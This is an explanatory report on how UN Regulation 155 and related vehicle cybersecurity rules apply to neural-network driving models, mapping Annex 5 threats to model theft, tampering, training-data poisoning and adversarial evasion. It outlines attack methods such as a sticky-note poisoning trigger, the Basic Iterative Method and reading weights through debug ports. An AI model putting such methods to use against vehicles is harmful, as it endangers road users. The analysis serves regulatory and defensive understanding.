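# Vehicle cybersecurity regulation and the protection of machine-learning models in cars

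## What do vehicle cybersecurity rules govern, and which models run in a car?

Vehicle cybersecurity regulation requires manufacturers to protect cars against digital attack before selling them. Its core is two United Nations rules from 2020, Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and Regulation 156 on software updates. The cars under these rules increasingly carry neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from recorded driving instead of from a programmer's instructions. Some find lanes, cars and pedestrians in a camera image, and others choose the car's path. A *driving model* is a trained network that does either job or both, and its *weights* are the learned numbers.

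A model's weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy, and someone who changes them can affect when a car brakes. Whether vehicle cybersecurity rules protect the weights depends on what the rules govern and where the weights are stored.

### Type approval and the bodies behind it

In much of the world, a manufacturer may not sell a new model of car until a public body has certified the design. The legal framework is a treaty, the 1958 Agreement, under which countries write common technical rules for vehicles and accept one another's certificates. The current text of the Agreement (United Nations, 2016) defines type approval as a procedure in which a country's approval authority declares, after the required checks, that a type of vehicle conforms to a UN regulation. The manufacturer then certifies that it built every vehicle it puts on the market to be identical to the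 approved one. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the country does not officially recognise UN approvals, according to Automotive World's *Does the US approach to cyber security make WP.29 redundant*.

Three bodies write the regulations. Governments and industry associations submit drafts to an informal working group on cyber security and software updates, known as the task force. The task force sits under GRVA, the UN's Working Party on Automated/Autonomous and Connected Vehicles, which sits under the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, or WP.29. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, listed Britain, Japan and the United States as chairs of the task force. The United States therefore helped to steer rules that do not bind carmakers in the US market. Once a text has passed WP.29,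 the UN notifies every country in the Agreement. The regulation stands unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, and it does not enter into force for a country that objects or opts out. Regulation 155 passed WP.29 on 24 June 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to *UN R155 compliance* by the vehicle-security company VicOne.

The task force also maintains the two regulations, and its listed work has not included AI. *CS/OTA updates informal group status report to GRVA* (2023), on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, records the British co-chair's explanation that the group's proposed mandate did not mention AI because the group had identified nothing specific to AI that it should deliver. A draft mandate of 30 June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA* (2026), would run until November 2029. It covers vehicles that several firms build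 in stages, software identification numbers and the cybersecurity provisions for automated driving systems, and the summary again lists no work on AI models. This suggests that nobody drafted the rules with model weights in mind, but it is only weak evidence about what the rules cover, since general wording can cover a driving model without naming it.

Each country that issues approvals appoints an approval authority, which may delegate testing and inspection to a testing organisation called a technical service. The British authority is the Vehicle Certification Agency, whose *Cyber Security and Software Updating* states that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155. A company that trains a driving model and sells it to a carmaker therefore does not apply for approval itself. The carmaker is responsible for the model and passes security requirements to the company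 by contract.

Every country that applies a UN regulation has to accept the others' approvals without further testing. This saves manufacturers duplicated work, but it also means that a lenient assessment in one country can give a vehicle access to all the others' markets. Germany has complained of a related problem, in which one authority certified a manufacturer's security processes and another approved the vehicle, making both assessment and enforcement harder. The papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) for the task force's April 2026 meeting include a German proposal that a single authority should handle both certification and approval, and British comments that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers who use several authorities.

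### What is law, and from when

Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to run an audited cyber security management system (CSMS) and to protect each type of vehicle against the risks it finds. Regulation 156 requires an equivalent software update management system (SUMS), so that updates leave the vehicle safe and in line with its approval. ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard published in August 2021, sets out how to manage cyber risk over a vehicle's whole life.

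The two regulations are law, but the standard is voluntary. Still, the Vehicle Certification Agency says Regulation 155's requirements map closely onto the standard, and most manufacturers build their CSMS on it. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), in the Official Journal of the European Union, cites the standard in a footnote as an example of what an authority's staff should know about.

Under the 1958 Agreement, a country that "applies" a UN regulation must accept vehicles approved under it, but may keep its own rules as an alternative. Compliance becomes compulsory only through domestic law. In April 2026 GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* listed 61 parties as applying that regulation, and the number that require it may well be smaller. Britain, for example, accepted approvals under both regulations for years before it required them.

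In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) makes Regulation 155 mandatory by listing it among the conditions for approving cars, vans, lorries and buses. Britain set its dates after a consultation, which the Department for Transport's *GB type approval scheme* reports. The statutory instrument that put them into law took effect on 13 November 2025, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025). In Japan, the transport ministry (MLIT)'s *サイバーセキュリティ及びプログラム等改変システムに係る基準* (2020) planned separate dates for cars that can receive over-the-air updates and cars that cannot. The last of those dates was 1 May 2026. By the summer of 2026, the remaining deadline for models already in production was 1 September. After an earthquake in Kumamoto disrupted suppliers, MLIT's *熊本地震を踏まえた自動車の安全・環境基準の適用延期* (2026) moved it to 1 November. China is outside this system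 and has a parallel national standard; VicOne gives its dates.

| Market and rule | New vehicle types | All new vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Regulation 155 | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| EU, Regulation 156 | 6 July 2022 if the maker's later updates affect approved features; otherwise 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 for complete vehicles with such updates |
| Great Britain, both regulations | 1 June 2026 | 1 June 2027 |
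| Japan, both regulations, cars with over-the-air updates | 1 July 2022 | 1 July 2024 |
| Japan, both regulations, other cars | 1 January 2024 | 1 November 2026, after postponement |
| China, GB 44495-2024 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2028 |

In Britain, the rules apply later to vehicles that a second firm finishes, such as a van body on a bought-in chassis. Regulation 155 applies to them from 1 June 2028 and Regulation 156 from 7 July 2029. In the EU, the software rule also applies to them from July 2029. The British scheme exempts cars built in small series, and none of these laws applies to cars already on the road. A car registered in the EU in 2023 under an older approval can therefore carry a driving model that no authority considered under Regulation 155.

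### The models in the car

*Automated driving as an AI application area*, by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes how automated cars use sensor data to drive. The input comes from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radio connections and data stored in the vehicle. Software processes these streams separately or merges them first. The result either goes to conventional software for further processing or directly controls the steering, brakes and accelerator. According to the BSI, by the start of 2022 drivers in Germany were already using cars that could take over the driving on the motorway at low speed and in good weather, and that asked the human to step in when they reached their limits.

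In that chain, a *perception network* turns sensor data into a description of the scene, such as where pedestrians and stop signs are and how the lane curves. A *planning network* turns that description into a path, which is a sequence of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. An *end-to-end network* does both at once, turning camera pixels into a path or even steering commands without an intermediate list of objects that an engineer could read.

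*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 survey by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues for two EU bodies, found that self-driving systems used many separate components, each with a subtask such as reading signs or estimating another car's speed. The BSI notes that AI is steadily replacing the classical algorithms around the neural networks, and that a central AI system could take over the remaining steps.

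In a car with separate networks, hand-written code between perception and the brakes can reject an absurd output, and a thief who copies one network gets only one part of the driving system. An end-to-end design has fewer places for such a check, though engineers can still add one after the network. It also puts most of the system's value in a single set of weights.

### The path of the weights

The weights begin as a file on a training server in a data centre. Engineers compress the file and compile it for the chip that will run it. A weight that took four bytes in training often takes one in the car, so a network of 100 million weights, for example, shrinks from 400 megabytes to 100, which fits on a memory stick.

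The training server may belong to a company other than the carmaker. Carmakers buy chips, control units and sometimes the whole driving system from other firms, and Dede and colleagues count third-party pre-trained models as part of the supply chain now. Two or three companies may therefore have copies of the same weights on their networks before the weights are installed in any car. The finished software package then goes to the factory, which installs it in new cars, and to an update server, from which cars already sold download new versions. A workshop can also load it by cable.

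In the car, the package sits in the permanent storage of an electronic control unit (ECU), one of the vehicle's built-in computers. When the car starts, a processor copies the weights into working memory, usually on separate chips on the same board. As each new camera frame arrives, the weights are fetched in portions by the accelerator, a chip designed for the large number of multiplications that a neural network needs. Encryption can hide the weights on the servers, in transit and in storage, but the accelerator has to multiply with the actual numbers, so the weights must be decrypted somewhere between storage and arithmetic. How exposed they are at that point depends on the unit's protective hardware.

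### Four ways to attack a driving model

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which means unauthorised people cannot read something, from integrity, which means they cannot change it. *Extraction* is obtaining a model's weights, or a working copy of the model, without permission, and it breaks confidentiality. An attacker can copy the file directly, or can feed the model many inputs, record its outputs and train a second network to imitate them. The second network behaves similarly but does not contain the original weights.

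*Tampering* breaks integrity. An attacker changes the model, its weights or the software that runs it, for example so that the car no longer reacts to a certain sign. The usual defence is a digital signature, a cryptographic seal that the car checks before loading the file.

*Data poisoning* breaks integrity earlier, in the training data. In an example from the BSI, an attacker adds mislabeled pictures of traffic signs with a yellow sticky note on them to the training set. The trained model then misreads any sign that has the note. It still reads ordinary signs correctly, so the manipulation is hard to find in testing. A signature does not help, because the manufacturer signs the model without knowing it is poisoned.

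*Evasion* changes the sensor input without changing the model. It compromises the integrity of the model's output, while the weights stay secret and unaltered. In the BSI's illustration, a small disturbance of the image makes the model read a stop sign as a 100 km/h limit. Dede and colleagues tested such attacks on a sign-recognition system. A sticker-like patch made the system read a "keep right" sign as "priority road", and a different disturbance made it report more than a hundred signs where there were two. They also wrote in 2021 that the evidence on attacks against AI in vehicles came from theory and from laboratories and other controlled settings, so these results show what is possible but give little indication of how often such attacks happen.

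Extraction and evasion are closer than they look. One of the techniques that Dede and colleagues demonstrate, the Basic Iterative Method, starts from an ordinary image *x* whose correct label is *y* and repeats a small step:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = clip( *x*ₖ + α · sign( ∇ₓ *L*(*x*ₖ, *y*) ) )

Here *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the gradient ∇ₓ*L* shows which direction to change each pixel to increase *L*. The attacker shifts each pixel by a small amount α in that direction, and the clip keeps the total change too small to notice. Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's weights. Attackers without them can use a similar network or repeated trials, but the results are less reliable. Model theft can therefore cause more than commercial loss, because the thief can use the stolen weights to develop attacks on every car that runs the same model.

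### The attacker who owns the car

A remote attacker has to get past the car's defences, often without knowing exactly what software is running, and the manufacturer may notice and fix the vulnerability. Someone who has the car avoids these obstacles. An owner can remove the electronic control unit (ECU), read its storage chips on a bench, monitor the connection between processor and memory, and look for debug ports, the test connections that engineers use during development. Regulation 155's threat list includes debug ports left over from development as a way into an ECU. If the unit is damaged in the process, the owner can buy another from a scrapyard.

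An owner who tampers with a driving model alters only one car, whereas an intruder on the update server could alter the whole fleet. Physical possession is a greater threat when the aim is to extract the model, because every car of the same type normally carries the same weights. A patient person with one scrapped control unit can therefore obtain the weights that a network intruder would have to steal from the manufacturer.

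The law is also harder to apply to owners than to intruders. An owner is entitled to be inside the car, and the text in the Official Journal of the European Union leaves it to other laws to determine what authorised parties may access. Scrapping a car does not end the exposure either, because its control units may still be inside when it reaches the breaker's yard. Under Regulation 155, a vehicle type's life lasts until the last vehicle of that type stops running, which for a popular car can be decades after the first ones are scrapped.

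## What does Regulation 155 require of a manufacturer?

Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to pass two assessments before it can sell a new type of car. First, an approval authority examines the company and its processes for handling cyber risk. Then an authority examines the design of the vehicle type, including whether the company applied those processes to it. Further duties begin with the first sale and last as long as any car of that type is still in use.

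### The certificate for the company

The manufacturer first applies for a Certificate of Compliance for its CSMS. It gives the authority a description of the system and a signed declaration that it has the necessary processes and will maintain them. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union defines a CSMS as a systematic, risk-based approach to the processes, responsibilities and governance that deal with cyber threats to vehicles. In practice, this means company procedures with people responsible for each. Audi's *Automotive security & safety* describes such a system, which Luxembourg's certification body, the SNCH, first certified in 2021. Audi is a German company, so its certificate also shows that manufacturers can choose an authority outside their home country.

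The processes have to cover a vehicle type's development, production and the years after production. Under paragraph 7.2, the manufacturer has to identify the risks to its vehicles, considering the threats listed in Annex 5 and any other relevant ones, and then assess, categorise and treat those risks. It has to test the security of each vehicle type and check that it has dealt with the risks appropriately. It then has to keep the risk assessment current, watch for attacks and new vulnerabilities, respond to them, and provide data for analysing attempted and successful attacks.

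Suppose a researcher publishes a way to read the storage of a chip that holds a carmaker's driving model. If the CSMS works, somebody at the company has the job of noticing the publication, and somebody else can identify which vehicle types contain the chip. The company revises the risk assessments for those types, decides whether and how urgently to fix the flaw, and records the decision. The regulation requires these steps but does not dictate what the company decides.

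The manufacturer must also show how it manages its dependence on suppliers and service providers. A supplier of a driving model cannot use trade secrecy to block the authority's checks, because the manufacturer or the supplier must disclose enough for the authority to carry them out. The authority must keep this material confidential.

These duties extend to the firms that supply a carmaker but not to the firms that buy from it. In April 2026 Britain pointed out to the UN task force that a company running a fleet of automated cars is a customer, not a supplier. An attacker who broke into such a company's computers might send unauthorised requests to the cars, and Regulation 155 does not define how to manage that risk, according to a summary of the British presentation on GlobalAutoRegs. Britain wanted to close the gap through Annex 5. The task force did not get to the proposal at its September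 meeting but invited members to consider a general update of the annex, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the minutes.

A certificate lasts at most three years. The authority may check at any time whether the manufacturer still meets the requirements, and must withdraw the certificate if it does not. The manufacturer must report any change that affects the certificate's relevance. Under guidelines from the Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport (2022), Italy's authority then decides whether the modified CSMS still complies or needs a renewal audit, and replies within about a month.

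If a certificate lapses or the authority withdraws it, the type approvals that depend on it are reviewed and may also be withdrawn. A carmaker that neglects its processes therefore risks losing approval for many models, which is the strongest sanction in the regulation.

### Approval of the vehicle type

A manufacturer with a valid certificate can apply for approval of a vehicle type. Two cars belong to the same type if they share the manufacturer's designation and the essential features of their electronic architecture and external interfaces that are relevant to cybersecurity. Under this definition, installing new model weights on unchanged hardware does not necessarily create a new type. The manufacturer must still notify the authority of any modification that affects the type's cybersecurity performance or its documentation.

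Paragraph 7.3 requires the manufacturer to identify the "critical elements" of the vehicle type. The regulation does not define the phrase or list any such elements, so the manufacturer must argue that a driving model is or is not one of them, and the authority can accept or dispute that argument.

The manufacturer must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that considers the individual elements of the vehicle, how they interact, and how they interact with systems outside the car. The assessment must cover every threat in Part A of Annex 5 and any other relevant risk. The authority has discretion on most points, but it must refuse approval if the manufacturer left out a listed threat.

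The manufacturer then has to protect the vehicle type against the risks it found, with proportionate mitigations. Annex 5 lists mitigations for the vehicle in Part B and for outside systems, such as the manufacturer's servers, in Part C. The manufacturer has to adopt the listed mitigations that are relevant to its risks. Where a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer has to find another that works.

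Before approval, the manufacturer must test whether its security measures are effective, and the authority then checks documents and tests a vehicle. The car needs measures to detect and prevent attacks, support the manufacturer's monitoring and provide forensic data, which are records an investigator can use to reconstruct what an attacker did. For example, a control unit might log each attempt to load software with an invalid signature. If the car offers a dedicated environment for aftermarket apps or services, the manufacturer must secure that as well.

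### Duties after the sale

The manufacturer must monitor vehicles continually, including those that already have an owner. It must be able to detect threats, vulnerabilities and attacks from vehicle data and logs, while respecting the privacy rights of owners and drivers, particularly on consent.

Monitoring works better against some attacks on driving models than others. A running, connected car can report an attempt to replace its software, but a scrapped control unit on a workbench sends no report when someone copies the model's weights. The manufacturer would probably learn of the theft only when the weights, or an attack built with them, turned up elsewhere.

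When monitoring reveals a problem that needs a response, the manufacturer must mitigate it "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define in days. How quickly the manufacturer must act depends on how it categorised the problem, so it could take much longer to mitigate a flaw that exposes a model's weights than one that lets an attacker apply the brakes.

At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring, including relevant information on new attacks, and confirm that the protections in its vehicle types still work. The authority must verify this information and, if necessary, require the manufacturer to fix any protections that no longer work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the CSMS certificate. Audi describes annual audits between its three-yearly recertifications, which is more than the regulation's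 wording requires.

Germany's proposal for a single authority would also determine who receives these reports. France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Britain joined the proposal in May 2026, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and parts suppliers, suggested instead including every authority involved in the reporting. The task force discussed the matter in September without reaching consensus.

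### Older designs, and the cars that left the market

A car on sale in 2024 could have electronics from a decade earlier, when its maker had no CSMS. The regulation makes two allowances for cars, vans, lorries, buses and trailers with a type approval first issued before 1 July 2024. If the manufacturer can show that it could not have developed the type in compliance with the CSMS, it only has to show that it "adequately considered" cyber security during development. If a mitigation from Annex 5 is not technically feasible, the manufacturer may use another appropriate one, provided it gives the authority its assessment of feasibility. For motorcycles and similar light vehicles, the cut-off is 1 July 2029.

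A 2022 amendment made clear that the allowances also apply to later extensions of the same approval, even after the cut-off date (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2022). A type approved in June 2024 can thus stay on the lighter terms for as long as its manufacturer keeps extending that approval.

The other requirements still apply to these older types. The manufacturer must produce a risk assessment, retrospectively if necessary, and the car must be able to detect attacks. The allowance for mitigations applies only where something is technically impossible, not where it is merely expensive.

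Porsche chose to end EU sales of several petrol cars rather than pay to adapt them to the regulation. The petrol Macan had been on sale since 2014, and Porsche had developed it before the details of the rules were final. The company told Autocar that it would not convert the platform to meet the EU's requirements (*Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end*). It planned to end EU sales in the spring of 2024 but continue selling the car in Britain, where the rule was not yet compulsory. Some months after announcing this, Porsche confirmed that the regulation would also end European sales of the petrol 718 Boxster and Cayman, as The Drive reported in *Porsche Will Stop Selling Boxster, Cayman in Europe Due to Anti-Hacking Law*. Porsche had meant to sell the petrol cars alongside their electric successors for a while. It considered the necessary changes too costly and time-consuming, according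 to DispatchLIVE's *End of the road for the petrol Porsche 718 and Macan in Europe* (2024).

Press reports at the time named nine models withdrawn because of the regulation. S&P Global Mobility, a market research firm, checked the list with its production forecasters and confirmed five: the Boxster, the 718 Cayman, the Macan, and Audi's R8 and TT. It estimated that adapting an existing model can easily cost more than $1 million, even for a very small car with few features, and concluded that withdrawal made sense for cars that sold in low numbers or were already close to retirement.

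A compliance cost of $1 million comes to $20 per car when spread over 50,000 cars, but $2,000 per car over 500. The Department for Transport's response to its consultation also includes the argument that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small manufacturers. Five withdrawn models, most of them sports cars, are thin evidence of the opening for Chinese brands in Europe that Hogg (2024) described in *Fortune*. They are better evidence that manufacturers cannot comply through paperwork alone, since Porsche gave up sales of a popular SUV because its electronics would have needed substantial engineering work.

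### Goals in place of techniques

The regulation rarely specifies what an engineer must build. It doesn't set a key length, require control units to check signatures when they start, or give a deadline for fixing a known flaw. Most of the key duties depend on how an adjective is interpreted. The Vehicle Certification Agency calls the regulation audit-based and says it needs a very different approach from conventional regulations, with interviews as well as an assessment of the management system.

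| Paragraph | Duty | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2.2.3 | Mitigate problems "within a reasonable timeframe" | How many days or months |
| 7.3.3 | Perform an "exhaustive" risk assessment | The method and the rating scale |
| 7.3.4 | Implement "proportionate" mitigations | How much risk may remain |
| 7.3.6 | Carry out "appropriate and sufficient" testing | Which tests, and how many |
| 7.3.8 | Use cryptographic modules in line with "consensus standards" | Which standards, and when a departure is justified |

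There is a good case for writing the rule this way, because attack techniques change faster than governments can amend a treaty rule, and a list of approved defences would soon be out of date. The rule also has to suit both a trailer with one control unit and a car that drives itself. Because the manufacturer must consider "any other relevant risk", an authority can ask about neural networks even though they do not appear in the text.

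The manufacturer rates its own risks, which is a problem because a company that rates the theft of its model weights as minor also lowers the level of protection that counts as proportionate. The authority can object, but it can't cite a number in the regulation to support its objection. Two authorities may also accept quite different levels of protection.

The drafters anticipated this second problem. Before granting its first approval, each authority must upload its assessment methods and criteria to a shared UN database, in enough detail to show the minimum performance it accepts. Other authorities have 14 days to comment. If they cannot settle a disagreement, GRVA must agree on a common interpretation, which then binds them all. The authorities still needed several workshops on how to apply the regulation, and WP.29 adopted the results as changes to its interpretation document in June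 2023, three years after passing the regulation.

On balance, the regulation's open wording seems right for threats that nobody can list in advance, but it works best when manufacturers have their own reasons to want good security. A carmaker will usually want to keep its newest model weights from competitors whatever the law requires, but it has much less reason to spend money protecting a neural network in a car it stopped building twelve years ago.

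### Who is answerable once production stops?

Governments were unsure about the post-production phase from the start. While the regulation was still a draft, Germany's expert told GRVA that it needed to consider provisions for a vehicle's lifetime, and Sweden's pointed to a suggestion that the UN might develop a harmonised framework for support after production, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. In March 2020 WP.29 discussed whether the 1958 Agreement offered a legal basis for such provisions. OICA argued that the Agreement sets the requirements for placing vehicles on the market, while a separate 1997 agreement covers checking that they remain in good condition, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement and lifetime/lifecycle considerations* (2020). Three months later WP.29 adopted Regulation 155 with the post-production phase included.

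Germany returned to the subject on 21 May 2026 in a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Request for guidance on vehicle compliance after the end of production*. It asked what the legal basis is for duties that continue after production ends, and which authority those duties are addressed to. It also asked what happens to vehicle safety when a manufacturer stops operating and can no longer fulfil them.

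These questions are awkward because of how the sanctions work. An authority can stop the sale of new cars by withdrawing the CSMS certificate and the approvals that rest on it, but this has no direct effect on a type that is already out of production. The authority can still put pressure on the manufacturer by threatening the approvals of models it continues to make, unless the manufacturer has closed.

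The manufacturer must keep the supporting material it showed at the time of approval for at least ten years after production ends, and the approval authority must keep the formal documentation for at least as long. After that, both may lawfully discard their records of how the manufacturer protected a driving model, even if cars on the road still use it.

German carmakers want a date after which active support may stop. The industry association VDA (2025) argues in *End of Cybersecurity-Support (EoCSS)* that nobody can deliver lifelong support. A manufacturer has to choose a car's hardware before it knows what attacks the car will face, and it usually cannot retrofit new protections once production ends. Makers of development tools and standard software support their own products only for a limited time. Maintaining the old tools also keeps scarce specialists working on obsolete systems.

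The VDA wants to sort a car's components into categories, one of which would include components for driving functions that directly affect safety, and let manufacturers set the minimum support period for each category. After that period, manufacturers would only observe the product passively, under their general duties. In June 2026 the association still listed this aim in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister, as *Einführung eines "End of Cybersecurity Supports (EoCSS)" in die UN ECE R155* (2025).

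The motoring club ADAC and seven trade associations reject the idea. In Kfzgewerbe's *Cybersecurity im Fahrzeugbestand sichern* (2026), they argue that the end of support would in effect be the end of the car, on a date its manufacturer chose. They say owners would bear the loss in value and roadworthy cars would be scrapped for lack of updates. Both sides have a financial interest, since support costs carmakers money and independent workshops depend on older cars for income.

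The VDA's technical point is still hard to dismiss for driving models. If a secret built into a chip protects the weights and someone finds a way to read that secret, a software update may not be able to repair the damage. This is a better argument for stronger hardware at the outset than for letting manufacturers stop watching for attacks or fixing the flaws that software can fix. Computer companies do publish support policies, and the trade magazine Automotive Fleet draws that comparison in asking what Tesla still owes the owners of its Model S and Model X. The comparison is limited, however, because a car without security updates can endanger pedestrians.

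The UN's interpretation document, in passages that the VDA quotes, allows a CSMS to include procedures for ending support of a vehicle type and for disconnecting functions that are not mandatory. A manufacturer could perhaps switch off the motorway assistant in an old car to remove one way of attacking the car. But the assistant's model weights would stay in the car's storage, where anyone with the control unit could still try to read them. The manufacturer also could not disconnect functions such as automatic emergency braking, which EU law requires in new cars.

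Neither the carmakers' proposal nor the associations' reply covers what happens if a manufacturer goes out of business. A support date and a lifelong duty both assume that the company can still provide support. If it fails, its update servers may shut down, and the keys for signing new software may pass to a liquidator or be lost. Owners could keep using their cars for years with the last driving model they received, and nobody could replace it.

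## Does Regulation 155 protect a driving model against copying and alteration?

Regulation 155 does not mention neural networks, so it protects a driving model only where its general wording about software and data applies. Most of that wording is in Annex 5, the list of threats that every manufacturer must consider. The annex covers the alteration of a model well, copying less well, and attacks that exploit what a network has learned only slightly.

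### Matching the attacks to Annex 5

Part A of the annex groups threats under numbered headings, with examples beneath them. Heading 19, for instance, is "Extraction of vehicle data/code", and row 19.1 is the theft of software from a car. Parts B and C give a mitigation for each example, usually one sentence with a code such as M7. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022) points out that different threats usually share a mitigation. M7, which requires access control to protect "system data/code", is the mitigation for fifteen examples, ranging from mileage fraud to stolen software.

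| Attack on a driving model | Closest row | Mitigation | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights from the car's storage | 19.1, extraction of proprietary software | M7, access control | Whether weights are software; whether to encrypt them |
| Opening the file without permission | 7.2, unauthorised access to files or data | M8, no unauthorised access to "system critical data" | Which data are system critical |
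| Intercepting an update | 7.1, interception of information | M12, protection of confidential data sent to or from the vehicle | Traffic between chips inside a control unit |
| Stealing the key that decrypts the weights | 19.3, extraction of keys | M11, secure key storage | Whether the weights need encryption at all |
| Reading memory through a debug port | 28.2, remainders from development | M23, best practice and testing | Which practice, and how much testing |
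| Copying the weights from a server | 1 and 3, back-end servers | M1, M2, M4, M5 and M8, controls on servers and staff | Whether a training server counts |
| Imitating the model from its outputs | None | None | The whole attack |
| Altering the model over a connection | 5.1 to 5.5, manipulation of code or data | M6, M7 and M10, secure design, access control and message checks | How to check a model already installed |
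| Replacing the model through an update | 12.1 to 12.4, compromised updates | M11 and M16, secure keys and update procedures | What makes a procedure secure |
| Restoring an old, weaker version | 6.3, replay and downgrade | M10, message checks | An old model still has a valid signature |
| Changing the weights in the control unit | 22.2, 23.1 and 25.1, malware, fabricated software and falsified parameters | M7, access control | Whether the car checks the model at each start |
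| Poisoning the training data | 27.1, compromised parts or supplies | M23, best practice | How to inspect training data or a finished model |
| Evasion by interfering with a sensor | 16.3, interference with sensors | M20, controls on systems with remote access | Sensors that have no remote access |
| Evasion by manipulating what a sensor collects | 32.1, physical manipulation | M9, prevention and detection of unauthorised access | Objects outside the car, such as road signs |

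### Copying the weights

Row 19.1 concerns "copyright or proprietary software", so software needs to be only one of the two. Many countries have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights, which are numbers that a computer produced in training. An authority does not have to answer that question, because a manufacturer that keeps its weights secret can call them proprietary either way.

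The word "software" is harder to apply to a weights file, which contains no instructions, only numbers for other software to multiply. A manufacturer could argue that the file is data and falls outside row 19.1. This argument is weak because the row is only an example under a heading that covers both data and code. Carmakers also install and update the weights as part of a software package, so they would find it awkward to treat the file as software in one procedure and as something else in another.

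The row is labelled "product piracy", which suggests that the drafters were thinking of counterfeit parts. A thief who has the weights can also compute disturbances that mislead every car running the same model, but an engineer who follows the label will probably count only lost sales. The authority can raise this risk under Annex 5, because the threat analysis must consider the possible impacts of an attack, and the annex lists effects on the safe operation of the vehicle among them.

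It is less clear how much protection M7 requires. A manufacturer could store its weights unencrypted and block every network and diagnostic route to them. This would control access through the unit's operating system, but someone could bypass the operating system by unsoldering the storage chip and putting it in a reader. For examples of suitable controls, M7 refers engineers to OWASP, a non-profit best known for its guidance on web applications, where attackers rarely have physical access to the server.

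The annex is stricter about other secrets. M11 requires secure storage for cryptographic keys and gives security modules as an example. M24 requires best practice in protecting the confidentiality of stored personal data. M12 protects confidential data, which could include weights, on the way to or from the vehicle. No mitigation requires the manufacturer to encrypt a driving model once it is in the car. If the manufacturer chooses to encrypt it, row 19.3 applies to the key, and the weights are better protected.

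An authority that wanted encryption could make two arguments. Row 26.2 lists insufficient use of cryptography to protect "sensitive systems", and paragraph 7.3.4 requires another mitigation where a listed one is not sufficient for the risk. For either argument, the authority would have to show that theft of the model is a serious risk. Even then, encrypting the file is not enough if the manufacturer leaves a debug port open, because the decrypted weights are in the processor's memory while it runs. Row 28.2, which covers such ports, is therefore at least as important for a driving model as the row on software theft.

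Rows 1 and 3 may not cover theft from a training server, because they belong to a group of threats to servers "related to vehicles in the field". An update server clearly fits that description, but a training server may hold next year's model, which no car on the road uses yet. Theft before launch exposes the weights just as thoroughly as theft afterwards. Although no row describes theft from a training server, an auditor can ask about that server under the manufacturer's duty to manage its dependence on suppliers and its own sub-organisations.

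An owner can imitate the model by training a second network on its recorded outputs, without extracting software or opening a protected file, so neither 19.1 nor 7.2 covers this. Only the general duty to consider "any other relevant risk" applies, and a manufacturer unaware of the technique is unlikely to list it as one.

### Altering the model

Annex 5 describes tampering much more fully. Row 5 covers attackers who use a connection to inject, overwrite or erase code or data in the vehicle. Row 12 covers attacks on updates, including attacks on updates by cable and theft of the software provider's keys. Row 23.1 covers fabricated software for the vehicle's control system. All three rows clearly apply to a driving model, either because they refer to data as well as code or because a replacement model would arrive as part of a software package.

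Row 25.1 fits a driving model even better, though its drafters may not have realised it. It covers falsifying the configuration parameters of a vehicle's key functions, such as brake data and the threshold for deploying an airbag. "Parameters" is also the usual technical word for a network's weights. The airbag threshold is a single number that determines when the airbag deploys. A driving model's millions of weights together determine when the car brakes, so there is no obvious reason to protect the threshold and not the weights.

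The mitigations are strongest while the model is in transit to the car. M10 requires the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives, which it can do by checking a digital signature on the update. Once the model is in storage, the relevant mitigation is again M7. The annex does not require the control unit to check the model's signature at every start-up, so an owner who rewrites the storage chip directly may face no further obstacle. Row 32.1 covers physical manipulation of hardware, and its mitigation, M9, requires measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access. An authority could cite M9 to ask for a start-up check.

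A signature also does not stop someone from reinstalling an old model with a known weakness, because the manufacturer's signature on that model is still genuine. Row 6.3 covers this kind of attack, a downgrade of a control unit's software, but the listed mitigation is the same verification of authenticity and integrity. The car also needs to check that the version is not older than the one it already has.

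Row 12.3 is relevant to data poisoning because it describes software that someone manipulated before an update while the update process remained intact, which is roughly what happens when a manufacturer signs a poisoned model. However, its mitigation is a secure update procedure, which would still deliver the poisoned model to every car. Row 27.1 is a better fit for a model bought from a supplier, since it includes software "engineered to enable an attack". Its mitigation, M23, requires best practice in development. Neither row includes a method for detecting poisoning.

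M7 has the same wording for theft and tampering, so the difference in how much a manufacturer must do about them comes from how each risk is rated. An altered model can make a car fail to brake, so a manufacturer would struggle to justify weak protection against tampering. Weak protection against copying is easier to justify if the manufacturer regards copying as a commercial matter.

### Deceiving an unaltered model

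Evasion neither reveals nor changes a model's weights. The closest entries in Annex 5 are two rows about sensors. Row 16.3 lists interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and its mitigation, M20, is to apply security controls to systems with remote access. This makes sense for a wireless key, but a camera filming a manipulated road sign has no remote access to secure.

Row 32.1 includes manipulation of the information that a sensor collects. Its example is a magnet held near the gearbox's Hall effect sensor, which detects magnetic fields. A misleading sticker does something similar to a camera, so a broad reading of the row could include it. The mitigation again does not suit the attack, because someone can put a sticker on a sign without gaining access to the car. Verifying messages does not help either, since the light from a road sign carries no digital signature.

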